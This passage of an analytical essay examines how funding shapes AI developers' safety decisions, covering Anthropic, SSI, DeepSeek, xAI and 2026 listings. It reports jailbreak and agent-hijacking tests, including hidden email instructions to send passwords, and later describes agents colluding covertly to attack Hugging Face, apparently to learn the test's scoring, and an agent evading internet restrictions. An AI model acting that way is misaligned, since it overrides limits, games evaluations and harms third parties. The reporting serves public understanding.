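The company argued that the policy gave its staff a commercial reason to solve safety problems, because they couldn't build the next product until they had done so. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, and the board had to consult the trust first, but the trustees couldn't veto a change.

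The policy affected at least one major release. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Days earlier, it had narrowed the level 3 security standard so that its defences no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic could argue that no company could fully meet the old standard, but relaxing a rule so soon before it applies gives outsiders less reason to trust a developer's future rules.

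Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors continued. The company also said that it often couldn't tell clearly from its tests whether a model had reached a dangerous level, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that one company could not build the strongest safeguards alone. For example, defending a model against the best-equipped spy agencies might require a government's help.

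Much of this is true. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the frontier may move to less careful companies. But Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and a promise to pause was valuable mainly because keeping it could be expensive. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw a draft and thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models' abilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. A monthly or quarterly report can describe each small increase accurately without requiring anyone to stop.

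Anthropic would now be only as cautious as its lead allowed, like the leading team in the race model. If three companies are level, each can say it has no significant lead, and none has to pause. The similar exception in OpenAI's 2025 policy is narrower because it depends on what a rival has released.

### Investors or rivals?

Anthropic cited its rivals as a reason for the change and wrote that reason into the policy, but the evidence linking the change to funding is circumstantial. Anthropic had announced its $30 billion round 12 days earlier, at a valuation that assumed years of rapid growth, and it had promised in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. An open-ended pause would have threatened both the growth and the purchase. But there is no public evidence that any investor asked for the change, and Anthropic had just received more money than ever before, so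 it wasn't giving in to a backer who could close the company. Amazon's largest commitments came in April 2026, too late to explain a decision made in February.

Funding probably mattered more at an earlier stage. Anthropic needed billions from outside to stay close enough to OpenAI and Google that a pause could mean losing the lead. If it had stayed smaller and relied on the money it raised in 2021 and 2022, it could easily have kept its promise, because it would seldom have had a model dangerous enough to test that promise. But it would also have had much less influence on what the leading companies did, and gaining that influence was the founders' reason for building frontier models.

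After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still paused some of its training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, in response to specific security failures. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will slow AI development in general only if the rest of the industry does too, though it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its competitors do.

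## Conjecture and Safe Superintelligence: venture capital for a safety promise

By 2023, Anthropic had a chatbot to sell as well as a promise to develop AI carefully. Two other companies have asked venture investors to pay mainly for safety. Former members of EleutherAI founded Conjecture in London in 2022 and planned to fund alignment research by selling products. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. SSI planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning a safe AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field.

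### Conjecture: products to pay for research

Unlike EleutherAI, which had an open chat server, Conjecture could control what its staff shared, and it adopted a policy of keeping risky findings private. The policy makes it less likely that safety research will help someone build a more dangerous system, but it also hides the research from the people best placed to find mistakes in it. Investors can ask to see private findings before investing, an option most outside researchers don't have.

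One of Conjecture's projects was Cognitive Emulation, which Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* describes as an architecture meant to limit an AI system's abilities and make it reason in ways people can understand and control. If a law firm used an ordinary language model to check contracts, the model might find the right clause without anyone knowing how. A system that fitted Singh's description would work through steps a lawyer could follow, and would lack abilities the job didn't need.

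A law firm might well pay for reasoning it can check, but it has less reason to pay for limits on what the model can do. If a rival's unrestricted model checks contracts just as well and also writes the firm's emails, the limited one is a worse buy. Tsoy's model of safety investment supports this view, since customers in it pay to prevent the failures that hurt them. Sales could therefore fund research on checkable reasoning without funding research on limits, which matters most for very powerful systems.

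Products also take up staff time. A small company that needs to show investors revenue before its first big round can't keep most of its engineers on research that has no customers. The product can't fund anything else until it succeeds, and by then the company may have hired mostly people who are good at making products.

### One goal and one product

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. On its website, SSI says it has "one goal and one product" and that its business model insulates its work from "short-term commercial pressures". It plans to advance its systems' abilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of them.

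OpenAI's founders tried to protect their lab by putting a nonprofit in charge of it. SSI was a commercial enterprise from the start, as Fortune (2024) reported, and its main protection was that it had no customers. A company with nothing on sale has no launch date to meet and no revenue to lose from a delay, so it avoids the kind of pressure that led OpenAI to limit its tests of GPT-4o to a week.

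SSI still faces pressure from rivals. An early objection was that it repeated a pattern in which people leave an AI company over safety and start another, which then joins the race. SSI's plan to advance capabilities quickly while keeping safety ahead also requires a way to tell whether safety is ahead, and its founding statement doesn't offer one.

### Who has invested in SSI

| Date | Sum | Valuation |
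|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Spring 2025 | $2 billion | $30–32 billion |
| July 2026 | reportedly about $5 billion, from Nvidia | not disclosed |

Greenoaks Capital led the 2025 round. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, gives the valuation as $30 billion, and The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* gives $32 billion. The $2 billion raised may explain the difference, because investors quote valuations both before and after adding the money raised.

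SSI had about 20 employees at the time, so its investors valued it at around $1.5 billion per employee. Anthropic, which had more than 1,000 staff and a product on the market, was valued that February at about $60 billion (Fortune, 2025), or less than $60 million per employee.

NVIDIA (2026) called its investment "substantial" but gave no amount. *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* attributes the $5 billion figure to people who spoke to Reuters and Bloomberg. Singh, citing The Economist, puts SSI's total funding at $8 billion. If both figures are right, a single chip company has supplied more than 60% of the money SSI has raised.

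The other investors include Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global and Alphabet. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026) reports that SSI used Alphabet's chips before the Nvidia deal. SSI now has two large suppliers that also own part of it, which should make it less dependent on either. Alphabet also owns Google DeepMind and a share of Anthropic, so it can expect to gain something whichever of the three does best.

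Very little is public about what these investors can demand. If the $5 billion and $32 billion valuations include the new money, the first two rounds sold about a quarter of the company, which would have left the founders and staff with most of the shares. But investors can have vetoes and board seats without a majority, and NVIDIA's announcement doesn't mention either. SSI's founding statement doesn't describe anything like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's old profit cap.

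Sutskever probably has more power over the investors than any contract gives them over him. Weiss counts control of a start-up's knowledge among the informal sources of influence over it, along with money and computing power. An investor who forced Sutskever out would own part of a company that had lost the main reason for its valuation. This leverage could protect a reckless decision as effectively as a cautious one.

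### Why pay for a company with nothing to sell?

SSI is the best-known of the "neolabs", research companies that raise large sums before they have a product. *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), Sina's Chinese version of a report by the venture firm Leonis Capital, counts 119 neolabs that have raised $94.3 billion since 2024, an average of almost $800 million each. Most have no revenue. Singh cites a narrower count by The Economist of 29 labs with $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% of those labs had released a commercial product.

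Leonis Capital explains why venture funds avoided this kind of research in the 2010s. A software start-up could spend a few million dollars and learn from users within months whether its idea worked. A company working on difficult hardware or science might need hundreds of millions and several years to find out. AI research is similarly uncertain and expensive, but a lab that makes a breakthrough can be selling it within months, as OpenAI and Anthropic have shown.

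Biotechnology companies also raise money for years before they sell anything, but their investors can check progress at fixed points, such as each phase of a clinical trial, and a regulator decides whether the drug may go on sale. Neolabs have no equivalent checks, and Leonis Capital finds that investors value them partly by who works there and who else wants to invest. A high valuation in one round can then help justify a higher one in the next.

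Investing in a company for its staff makes some sense if a larger company might buy it. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025, and SSI declined. If SSI's investors all hold the standard liquidation preference, a sale at $8 billion would return everything they had put in, even though that price is a quarter of the 2025 valuation.

But a would-be buyer can sometimes hire a company's employees instead of buying the company. Gross, then SSI's chief executive, left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever took over. Investors who value a lab at more than a billion dollars per employee are therefore taking a risk that investors in a factory don't face.

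Most of the possible return comes from a small chance of enormous success. Suppose an investor buys shares when SSI is worth $32 billion and expects one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | Chance | Value of SSI | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| It builds one of the most valuable AI systems | 3% | $2 trillion | $60 billion |
| A larger company buys it | 30% | $15 billion | $4.5 billion |
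| It fails | 67% | nothing | nothing |

The company's expected value is $64.5 billion, twice the valuation at which the investor bought. If the chance of the first outcome is 1% instead of 3%, the expected value falls to $24.5 billion and the shares are a bad buy. Nobody can distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance for a lab that shows its work to almost no one, so a well-informed investor could reasonably buy or decline. James Cham of Bloomberg Beta, which hasn't invested, called the investment "super-high risk".

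An SSI that proved how to make AI safe but let others build the most capable systems would probably be worth far less than $2 trillion. Investors in the later rounds therefore need it to succeed at both safety and capabilities, and they would lose much more money if it fell behind in capabilities than if it were slightly less careful than it had planned.

### How long can the insulation last?

SSI can do without customers only as long as its cash lasts, and computing power uses up cash quickly. Suppose 50 employees cost $100 million a year and computing costs $300 million. At that rate, $3 billion would last seven and a half years. SSI expects the Nvidia deal to increase its computing power about tenfold. If its computing bill also rose tenfold, even $8 billion would last only about two and a half years, though the bill would rise less than that because newer chips do more work per dollar.

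Nvidia says the partnership is meant to "rapidly accelerate" SSI's growth. It also has a commercial reason to want that growth, because a chip seller gains more from a lab that trains larger and larger models than from one that spends a year thinking. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that SSI will probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors.

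A stock market listing would be an unusual way for SSI to raise money before it has sales. According to Minval Politika's Russian-language account of a *Financial Times* analysis, 6,883 companies have their main listing in the United States, and analysts expect only 243 of them to have no revenue in the next year. If SSI needs another large sum, it will probably have to persuade private investors again, and they may want to see some evidence of progress.

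Globes reported in August 2026, without naming its source, that by some estimates investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, announced that he had access to an unnamed model that would be the most important release of the year, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). Many people assumed he meant SSI's. Soon afterwards, Gavin Baker of the investment fund Atreides said that SSI would release its first model within days. Both men's firms own shares in SSI and benefit from excitement about it. By early October, SSI hadn't announced a release.

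Releasing a model before superintelligence would be a large change from the original plan, but Sutskever had started to reconsider that plan before the Nvidia deal. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that he now placed more importance on deploying AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine a very powerful system until they see one. He also argued that AI was returning to an "age of research", in which new ideas would matter more than making models bigger.

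There is a good safety argument for gradual release. Users and outside researchers can find faults in an early model while it is still fairly weak, and governments get time to respond. A lab that releases nothing until it has a superintelligence would have to find every serious fault itself. But gradual release also gives investors evidence of progress and might bring in revenue. Since safety and money both favour it, outsiders can't tell from the decision which matters more at SSI.

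### Almost nothing to inspect

SSI had published no research results by August 2026, two years after its founding. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the company discouraged employees from naming it on LinkedIn and required job candidates to put their phones in a signal-blocking container before entering the office. This secrecy may be sensible if SSI has found a faster route to powerful AI, since publishing it would help every competitor. It would also make sense for an ordinary company guarding a trade secret.

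The usual signs of a good safety culture are therefore missing. Outsiders don't know how much of SSI's computing power goes to safety, or whether anyone there could overrule Sutskever. SSI has released nothing whose testing they could compare with a published policy. Nvidia got what it calls "rare access" to the research before it invested. That suggests there was something worth seeing, but Nvidia was evaluating an investment, and it has published nothing about whether SSI's methods are safe.

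Rumours about SSI's first model show why more information would be useful. Globes reports speculation that SSI has found a way for a model to keep learning after release by changing its own parameters as it reads. Current models generally keep the same parameters until their developer trains them again. If the rumours are true, tests before release would cover only the model's initial state, and two customers could end up with systems that behave differently. Some experts quoted by Globes expect the method to make the model safer, because they think SSI has stopped it from losing its restraints as it learns. Outsiders would need to test the model repeatedly over months to check whether it stays safe.

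### Should there be more safety-minded start-ups?

Some alignment researchers and entrepreneurs want many more companies like these. Their first argument is that start-ups give safety research access to money it wouldn't otherwise get, because venture funds can invest in companies but generally can't donate to charities. Successful start-ups would also produce employees rich enough to fund the next group of start-ups, and teams that had finished difficult projects together.

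They also argue that a company can work on a small part of the alignment problem and learn from its customers whether the solution helps. A research group that takes on the whole problem may go for years without knowing if it is making progress.

The main objection is that founders who need money will work on whatever impresses investors. They may choose techniques that improve today's products but will fail on more capable systems, or gradually turn into ordinary AI developers. Supporters take this seriously but reply that researchers can often detect when a technique stops working on larger models, and that nonprofits have to please their donors too. The second reply is fair, though donors who care about safety will usually be pleased by different things than investors who need a very large return.

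Supporters are less worried about speeding up AI, because so many more people already work on making it more capable. One of them guesses that voluntary restraint by safety-minded people slows capabilities by at most 5% while probably halving progress on safety. On those figures, if dangerous AI were ten years away without this restraint, restraint would delay it by about six months but reduce the safety work done by then from ten years' worth to about five. In a survey by some of the same people, about 70% of alignment researchers disagreed that everyone should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities.

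The estimate is a guess, and it describes an average. It seems reasonable for a small company that makes AI systems easier to understand, but it is a poor guide to SSI, whose investors are paying for the chance that a few exceptional people will find something the big companies have missed. If they do, SSI could speed up AI more than hundreds of ordinary researchers would, even though it is a safety-minded start-up.

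How investors expect to get their money back also affects the research. If superintelligence is only three to five years away, the largest AI companies may soon be desperate for alignment expertise, and selling to one of them could be a safety start-up's best exit. A sale would suit a venture fund's timetable and put the work where it is most needed. But the prospect of a sale would also give the start-up a reason to keep its best safety methods secret until then, even though other developers could be using them in the meantime. After the sale, the buyer would decide what to do with the methods.

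Funds and founders also face different risks. A fund can lose its money on nine companies and do well from the tenth, while a founder usually has only one. Founders who take as much risk as their investors may gamble on an approach that is unlikely to work when a more modest one would have done more good. Under one proposal, safety start-ups would put some of their shares into a common trust, so that each gains when another succeeds. In the race model, this would lower the enmity between them and so weaken the incentive to skimp on safety. It would do much less to lower enmity with rivals outside the trust, which would probably include the largest companies.

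The case for venture funding looks strongest for companies that sell safety products and services, such as testing or tools that other developers use to find faults. Their revenue grows when customers want more safety, so the investors' interests and the public's are fairly close. The case is weaker for a company that sells something else to pay for its research, as Conjecture planned to. It is weakest for a lab like SSI, which can give its investors the return they hope for only by building the powerful system it wants to make safe.

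## DeepSeek and xAI: money from a founder or parent company

DeepSeek had no outside investors for its first three years. Its founder, the Chinese hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng, paid for it through his own firm. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and stayed in charge while it raised tens of billions of dollars from investors. At both companies, the founder could set the pace and the safety rules without investors' agreement.

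### A hedge fund buys chips

Liang's firm, High-Flyer, trades shares using mathematical models, and it already employed people who worked on AI. In 2021 he began buying thousands of Nvidia's graphics processors, before the United States limited exports of AI chips to China, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Fortune (2025). One of his business partners remembered him talking about a cluster of 10,000 chips. Liang couldn't explain what it was for beyond saying it would change the game, and the partner didn't take him seriously. He didn't need money from an outside investor, who might well have turned him down too.

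High-Flyer lost money after Chinese regulators cracked down on trading firms like it. In April 2023, it announced that it would explore AGI, and it set up DeepSeek soon afterwards. Fortune describes this as a move to fit China's growing focus on advanced AI. The money was private, but government policy probably influenced how High-Flyer spent it.

In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with the Chinese business publication 暗涌Waves, Liang said he avoided venture capital because funds need an exit and want products quickly, so a company that put research first would struggle to raise money from them. High-Flyer already had chips and engineers. In a later interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that money wasn't a problem for DeepSeek but the shortage of advanced chips was. High-Flyer was then DeepSeek's only funder, and DeepSeek had no plans to look for others.

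### The pace of releases

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It updated R1 in May, then released V3.1 in August, V3.2 in December, and a preview of V4 in April 2026. DeepSeek released a notable model every few months even though it had no investors to impress.

The larger version of V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. It can take in a million tokens at once, enough for several long books. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, states that at that length the model needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory for storing earlier text that V3.2 needed. These reductions matter more to a developer that can't freely buy the best chips.

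The report puts V4 about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, puts it about eight months behind overall. Some of the difference comes from the choice of tests. In CAISI's testing, V4 scored 74% on a public set of programming problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train on public problems, deliberately or by accident, so the private test is probably the better guide to how V4 handles unfamiliar work. CAISI also found V4 cheaper than a US model of similar ability on five of seven tests.

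### Why DeepSeek gives its models away

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. Liang told interviewers that a lead based on secrecy is temporary, since OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. He thought a company's lasting advantage was its staff and what they learn, and that publishing helps attract good people.

His argument makes more sense for a company that is behind, and DeepSeek has had little lead to lose. Publishing can still help other companies catch up.

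The founder's money may not explain this openness, because Chinese developers with several kinds of funding publish their models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, publishes powerful models even though it has outside investors, who might object to giving away the main product. So does Z.ai, which has been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026. Publishing is a common way for Chinese developers to win users from better-known American companies.

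### Investors without votes

High-Flyer had enough money to run a research lab, but not to compete indefinitely with the largest companies. The firm reportedly managed $8 billion, but most of the money in a hedge fund belongs to its clients. If High-Flyer charged them 2% a year plus 20% of profits, and earned a 15% return, it would collect $160 million in fees and $240 million from profits, or $400 million before paying its staff.

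In June 2026, DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round. On the assumptions above, High-Flyer would have needed more than 18 years to earn that much. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was valued at more than 350 billion yuan ($52 billion), according to a stock exchange filing by a luggage maker that had invested indirectly.

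The terms gave most investors very little control:

- They had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and they got no votes in DeepSeek.
- They can't sell for five years.
- China's state-backed AI fund was the exception. It invested directly and kept its votes.

The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports these terms. Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan, or 40% of the round. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) quotes a source as saying that Liang told investors at an online meeting in May that DeepSeek wanted to make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

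A venture fund in the middle of its ten-year life would normally hesitate to lock up its money for five years without voting rights. Some of DeepSeek's backers had other reasons to invest. The battery maker CATL, for example, is trying to sell power equipment to AI data centres (The Information, 2026). It may gain customers from a boom in Chinese AI even if its DeepSeek shares do badly.

By late November, DeepSeek had raised roughly another 100 billion yuan, at an implied value of $86 billion. Liang's stake fell from 81.65% in June to 67.4%, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Chinese company law generally requires two thirds of the votes to change a company's articles or approve a merger. If his votes match his shareholding, Liang can still do both alone, by a margin of less than one percentage point. Even a small further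 round would take him below two thirds unless he bought some of the shares himself.

DeepSeek is also preparing for a possible stock market listing in 2027, and The Information reported in May that it was planning ways to earn revenue. It was a good example of a founder-funded project for most of its history, but since mid-2026 it has had outside shareholders, whom its founder can outvote.

### What outside testers found

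CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared R1, R1's May update R1-0528, and V3.1 with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss. The evaluation covered 19 benchmarks, including tests of two kinds of attack.

The first was jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but with a common jailbreak it complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

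The other was agent hijacking. An AI agent often has to read emails, websites or files that strangers have written, and CAISI explains that an attacker can hide instructions in them. For instance, an agent summarising someone's inbox might find an email with an instruction to send the user's passwords to the attacker. Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading US models to follow such instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ratio alone doesn't show how often agents were hijacked, but a company that gives an agent access to its email should worry about a difference that large.

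### Was the evaluation fair?

The announcement of these results was openly political. In it, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests were part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed CAISI to study Chinese models.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the evaluation a hit piece. He makes "uncensored" models, so he is not neutral, but several of his objections are worth answering.

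He says, fairly, that outsiders can't check CAISI's private tests, though publishing them would let developers train on them. He also says that CAISI should have included other open models, such as Meta's Llama, because open models tend to have weaker safeguards whoever makes them. CAISI did include gpt-oss, but one open US model isn't enough to separate the effect of openness from that of DeepSeek's choices. He points out that DeepSeek's app sends data to China while a downloaded copy of the model doesn't. That difference matters for privacy but doesn't affect how easy the model is to jailbreak.

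Hartford attributes the jailbreak results to DeepSeek spending less on safety training. If he is right, that explains the weakness but doesn't make the model any safer.

Another difficulty is that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains. The tests therefore left out the extra filters in DeepSeek's official service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 can't be downloaded, so users can reach them only through services that their developers can protect. The comparison is unfair to DeepSeek's app, but it is the right test of what anyone can do with a downloaded copy.

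Researchers outside the US government found similar weaknesses earlier in 2025. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that the models handled direct harmful requests well but were vulnerable to jailbreaks, and that their safety differed considerably between Chinese and English. But *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of direct requests. It also found that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on R1 itself and on models from Google and Meta. Both studies found R1 less safe than V3, an earlier DeepSeek model without R1's reasoning training. The political tone of CAISI's announcement is therefore not a reason to dismiss the weakness it reported, although the exact percentages depend on the questions and jailbreaks used.

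### DeepSeek's own testing

The paper that DeepSeek published with R1 in January 2025 had no safety report. DeepSeek added details about safety during peer review for the version that Nature published that September. That version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), rates the model's own safety as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rating is higher with the filters of DeepSeek's service switched on.

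The longer journal version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the safety testing. DeepSeek compared R1 with other leading models on six public safety tests and on its own set of harmful requests, sorted by type. It also tested R1 in different languages and against jailbreaks, and reported results with and without its filters. This is much more than a general promise that the model is safe, and DeepSeek acknowledges that open models can be misused. But people had been downloading R1 for months by the time this version appeared.

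DeepSeek doesn't seem to do this regularly. The V4 report has chapters on the model's design, training and test scores, but none on safety. In May 2026, CAISI evaluated V4's ability and cost but didn't test its safeguards.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which included DeepSeek's V4 among its comparison models, found that none of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model also seemed to resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open models tested, though it answered more sensitive biology questions than US models did. Being Chinese and open therefore doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's results.

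### xAI: outside money, one man in charge

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The company began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the legal form Anthropic uses. By May 2024 it had given up that status without announcing it, CNBC reported in 2025, citing state records. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding purpose.

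xAI's decision to drop its benefit corporation status may have made little practical difference. Weiss advises regulators to consider who holds power in a company rather than its legal form, and Musk held that power at xAI throughout. But a benefit corporation has a stated duty that shareholders can cite, and xAI gave up that duty while it was still raising its first large sums.

xAI announced funding rounds of $6 billion in May 2024, $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026. Its backers included the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, as well as Nvidia. This makes xAI a different case from DeepSeek, which had no venture money at all in its early years. Investors in xAI were betting on Musk, and he used his control freely. In March 2025, xAI bought X, his social network, and in February 2026 SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI. Musk ran the company on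 each side of both deals.

The money let Musk build quickly. xAI says it assembled a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days, and doubled it in another 92. It saved some of that time by running gas turbines on the site before the county had issued permits for them. Environmental groups objected to the pollution. The company and local officials said that temporary turbines didn't need permits, and in July 2025 the county approved 15 turbines. If xAI had waited for the permits and a full grid connection, it would have started training much later.

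### Grok 4 and the missing report

xAI released Grok 4, its most powerful model at the time, on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly. They worked for competitors, but both of their companies did usually publish such reports. xAI had also promised to finish its frontier safety policy by May, and had missed its own deadline.

xAI published both documents on 20 August, six weeks after the release. The model card covered subjects such as harmful requests, hijacking and dangerous knowledge of biology. As with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, customers and outside researchers had nothing to check in the meantime.

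Grok's public failures were more obvious than those of most chatbots, partly because it replies to people on X where everyone can see:

| Date | What Grok did | xAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects | Blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions, then published those instructions and promised round-the-clock monitoring |
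| July 2025 | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, the day before Grok 4's release | Apologised, blamed a faulty update that had been active for 16 hours, and removed it |
| January 2026 | Made sexualised pictures of real women and children from photographs | Limited the tool to paying users, then said it would block such edits of real people |

Weiss distinguishes conflicts of interest, in which managers put something else ahead of safety, from failures of competence, in which they don't notice a risk or don't know how to deal with it. xAI's explanations for the first two incidents describe failures of competence. They may be accurate, but xAI chose to release a new flagship model the day after a serious failure. The third incident involved a feature whose abuse was easy to predict, and xAI's first response left it available to anyone who paid.

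Musk had other businesses at risk, including a social network that depended on advertisers and faced regulators in many countries. In the economic models, that exposure is a reason for caution, but xAI wasn't noticeably cautious. An owner may underestimate a danger or care more about catching up.

### SpaceX goes public

When SpaceX went public in June 2026, ordinary investors could buy into xAI for the first time, but only as part of a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. That summer, Axios reported that the shares had closed 15% below their listing price and 49% below their peak.

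Axios linked the fall partly to investors' doubts about SpaceX's AI business. A low share price makes it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares, so Musk has a new reason to want impressive models soon. But shareholders still can't remove a founder who controls the votes. SpaceX can also use income from its rockets and satellites to keep the AI project going through a bad year, much as Google supported DeepMind.

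### Other explanations

In its early years, DeepSeek released models quickly and said little about their safety, even though no venture investor was pushing it. xAI did the same with money from investors who didn't control the company. Two cases are too few to show that a founder's money causes this behaviour, or that venture investors would have demanded more safety testing.

Both companies also started late, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, and had to catch up with competitors that had years of experience. As the race model predicts, this may have tempted them to skip precautions, regardless of who funded them. A small new company may also have few safety researchers when its first strong model is ready.

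DeepSeek, in China, had limited access to chips and a government that wanted Chinese AI to succeed, while xAI, in the United States, could buy almost any chip it could afford. Chinese developers must also follow their government's rules on what a chatbot may say. Complying with these rules takes up some of the effort that a company spends on safety, but the rules don't address most of the risks that CAISI tested.

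The founders' views matter more at DeepSeek and xAI than in most of the other cases, because nobody could easily overrule them. Musk had warned about AI for years and still released Grok 4 without a safety report. Liang spoke mostly about research and intelligence. Either could have delayed a model for six months without asking an investor. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer have as much freedom to do that.

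## The stock market in 2026: Anthropic lists and OpenAI waits

Anthropic and OpenAI both filed preliminary paperwork to list on the stock market in June 2026. That summer, both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and both stopped some of their work. OpenAI then postponed its listing. Anthropic went ahead, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

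### Break-ins, pauses and a shelved model

The largest attack, on Hugging Face, happened between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. OpenAI had meant to keep the roughly 1,200 agents in the test isolated from each other, but METR, which investigated, reported in August that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

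On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly. The incidents went back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

The pauses that followed mostly affected reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward signal when it succeeds.

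| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Training in its higher-risk practice environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| Anthropic | External tests of its models' hacking abilities | No length given |
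| OpenAI | All other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | From late September, with no end date given |

OpenAI described its August pauses in the post *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI's September pause came after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on the 20th and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

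Days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

Shelving a finished model is expensive, so it is strong evidence that safety concerns can still change what OpenAI releases. The August pauses are weaker evidence, because they were short and came after agents had already attacked a real company. There is no public evidence that investors asked for or resisted these decisions. They had reason to accept them, because an accident that leads to lawsuits can cost them more than a delay. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

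### Why OpenAI might want to wait

Altman said in September that OpenAI had delayed its plans to list. There is a reasonable safety argument for the delay. A listed company's share price can fall within minutes of a training pause, and shareholders may then press the company to resume. If AI development is entering its most dangerous period, a company might not want investors trading on its decisions every day.

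In late September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. For $30 billion, investors would get about 2% of the company, and OpenAI would have to be worth about $4.2 trillion for them to triple their money. Like public shareholders, they would want fast growth, but they couldn't sell their shares as easily if a pause disappointed them.

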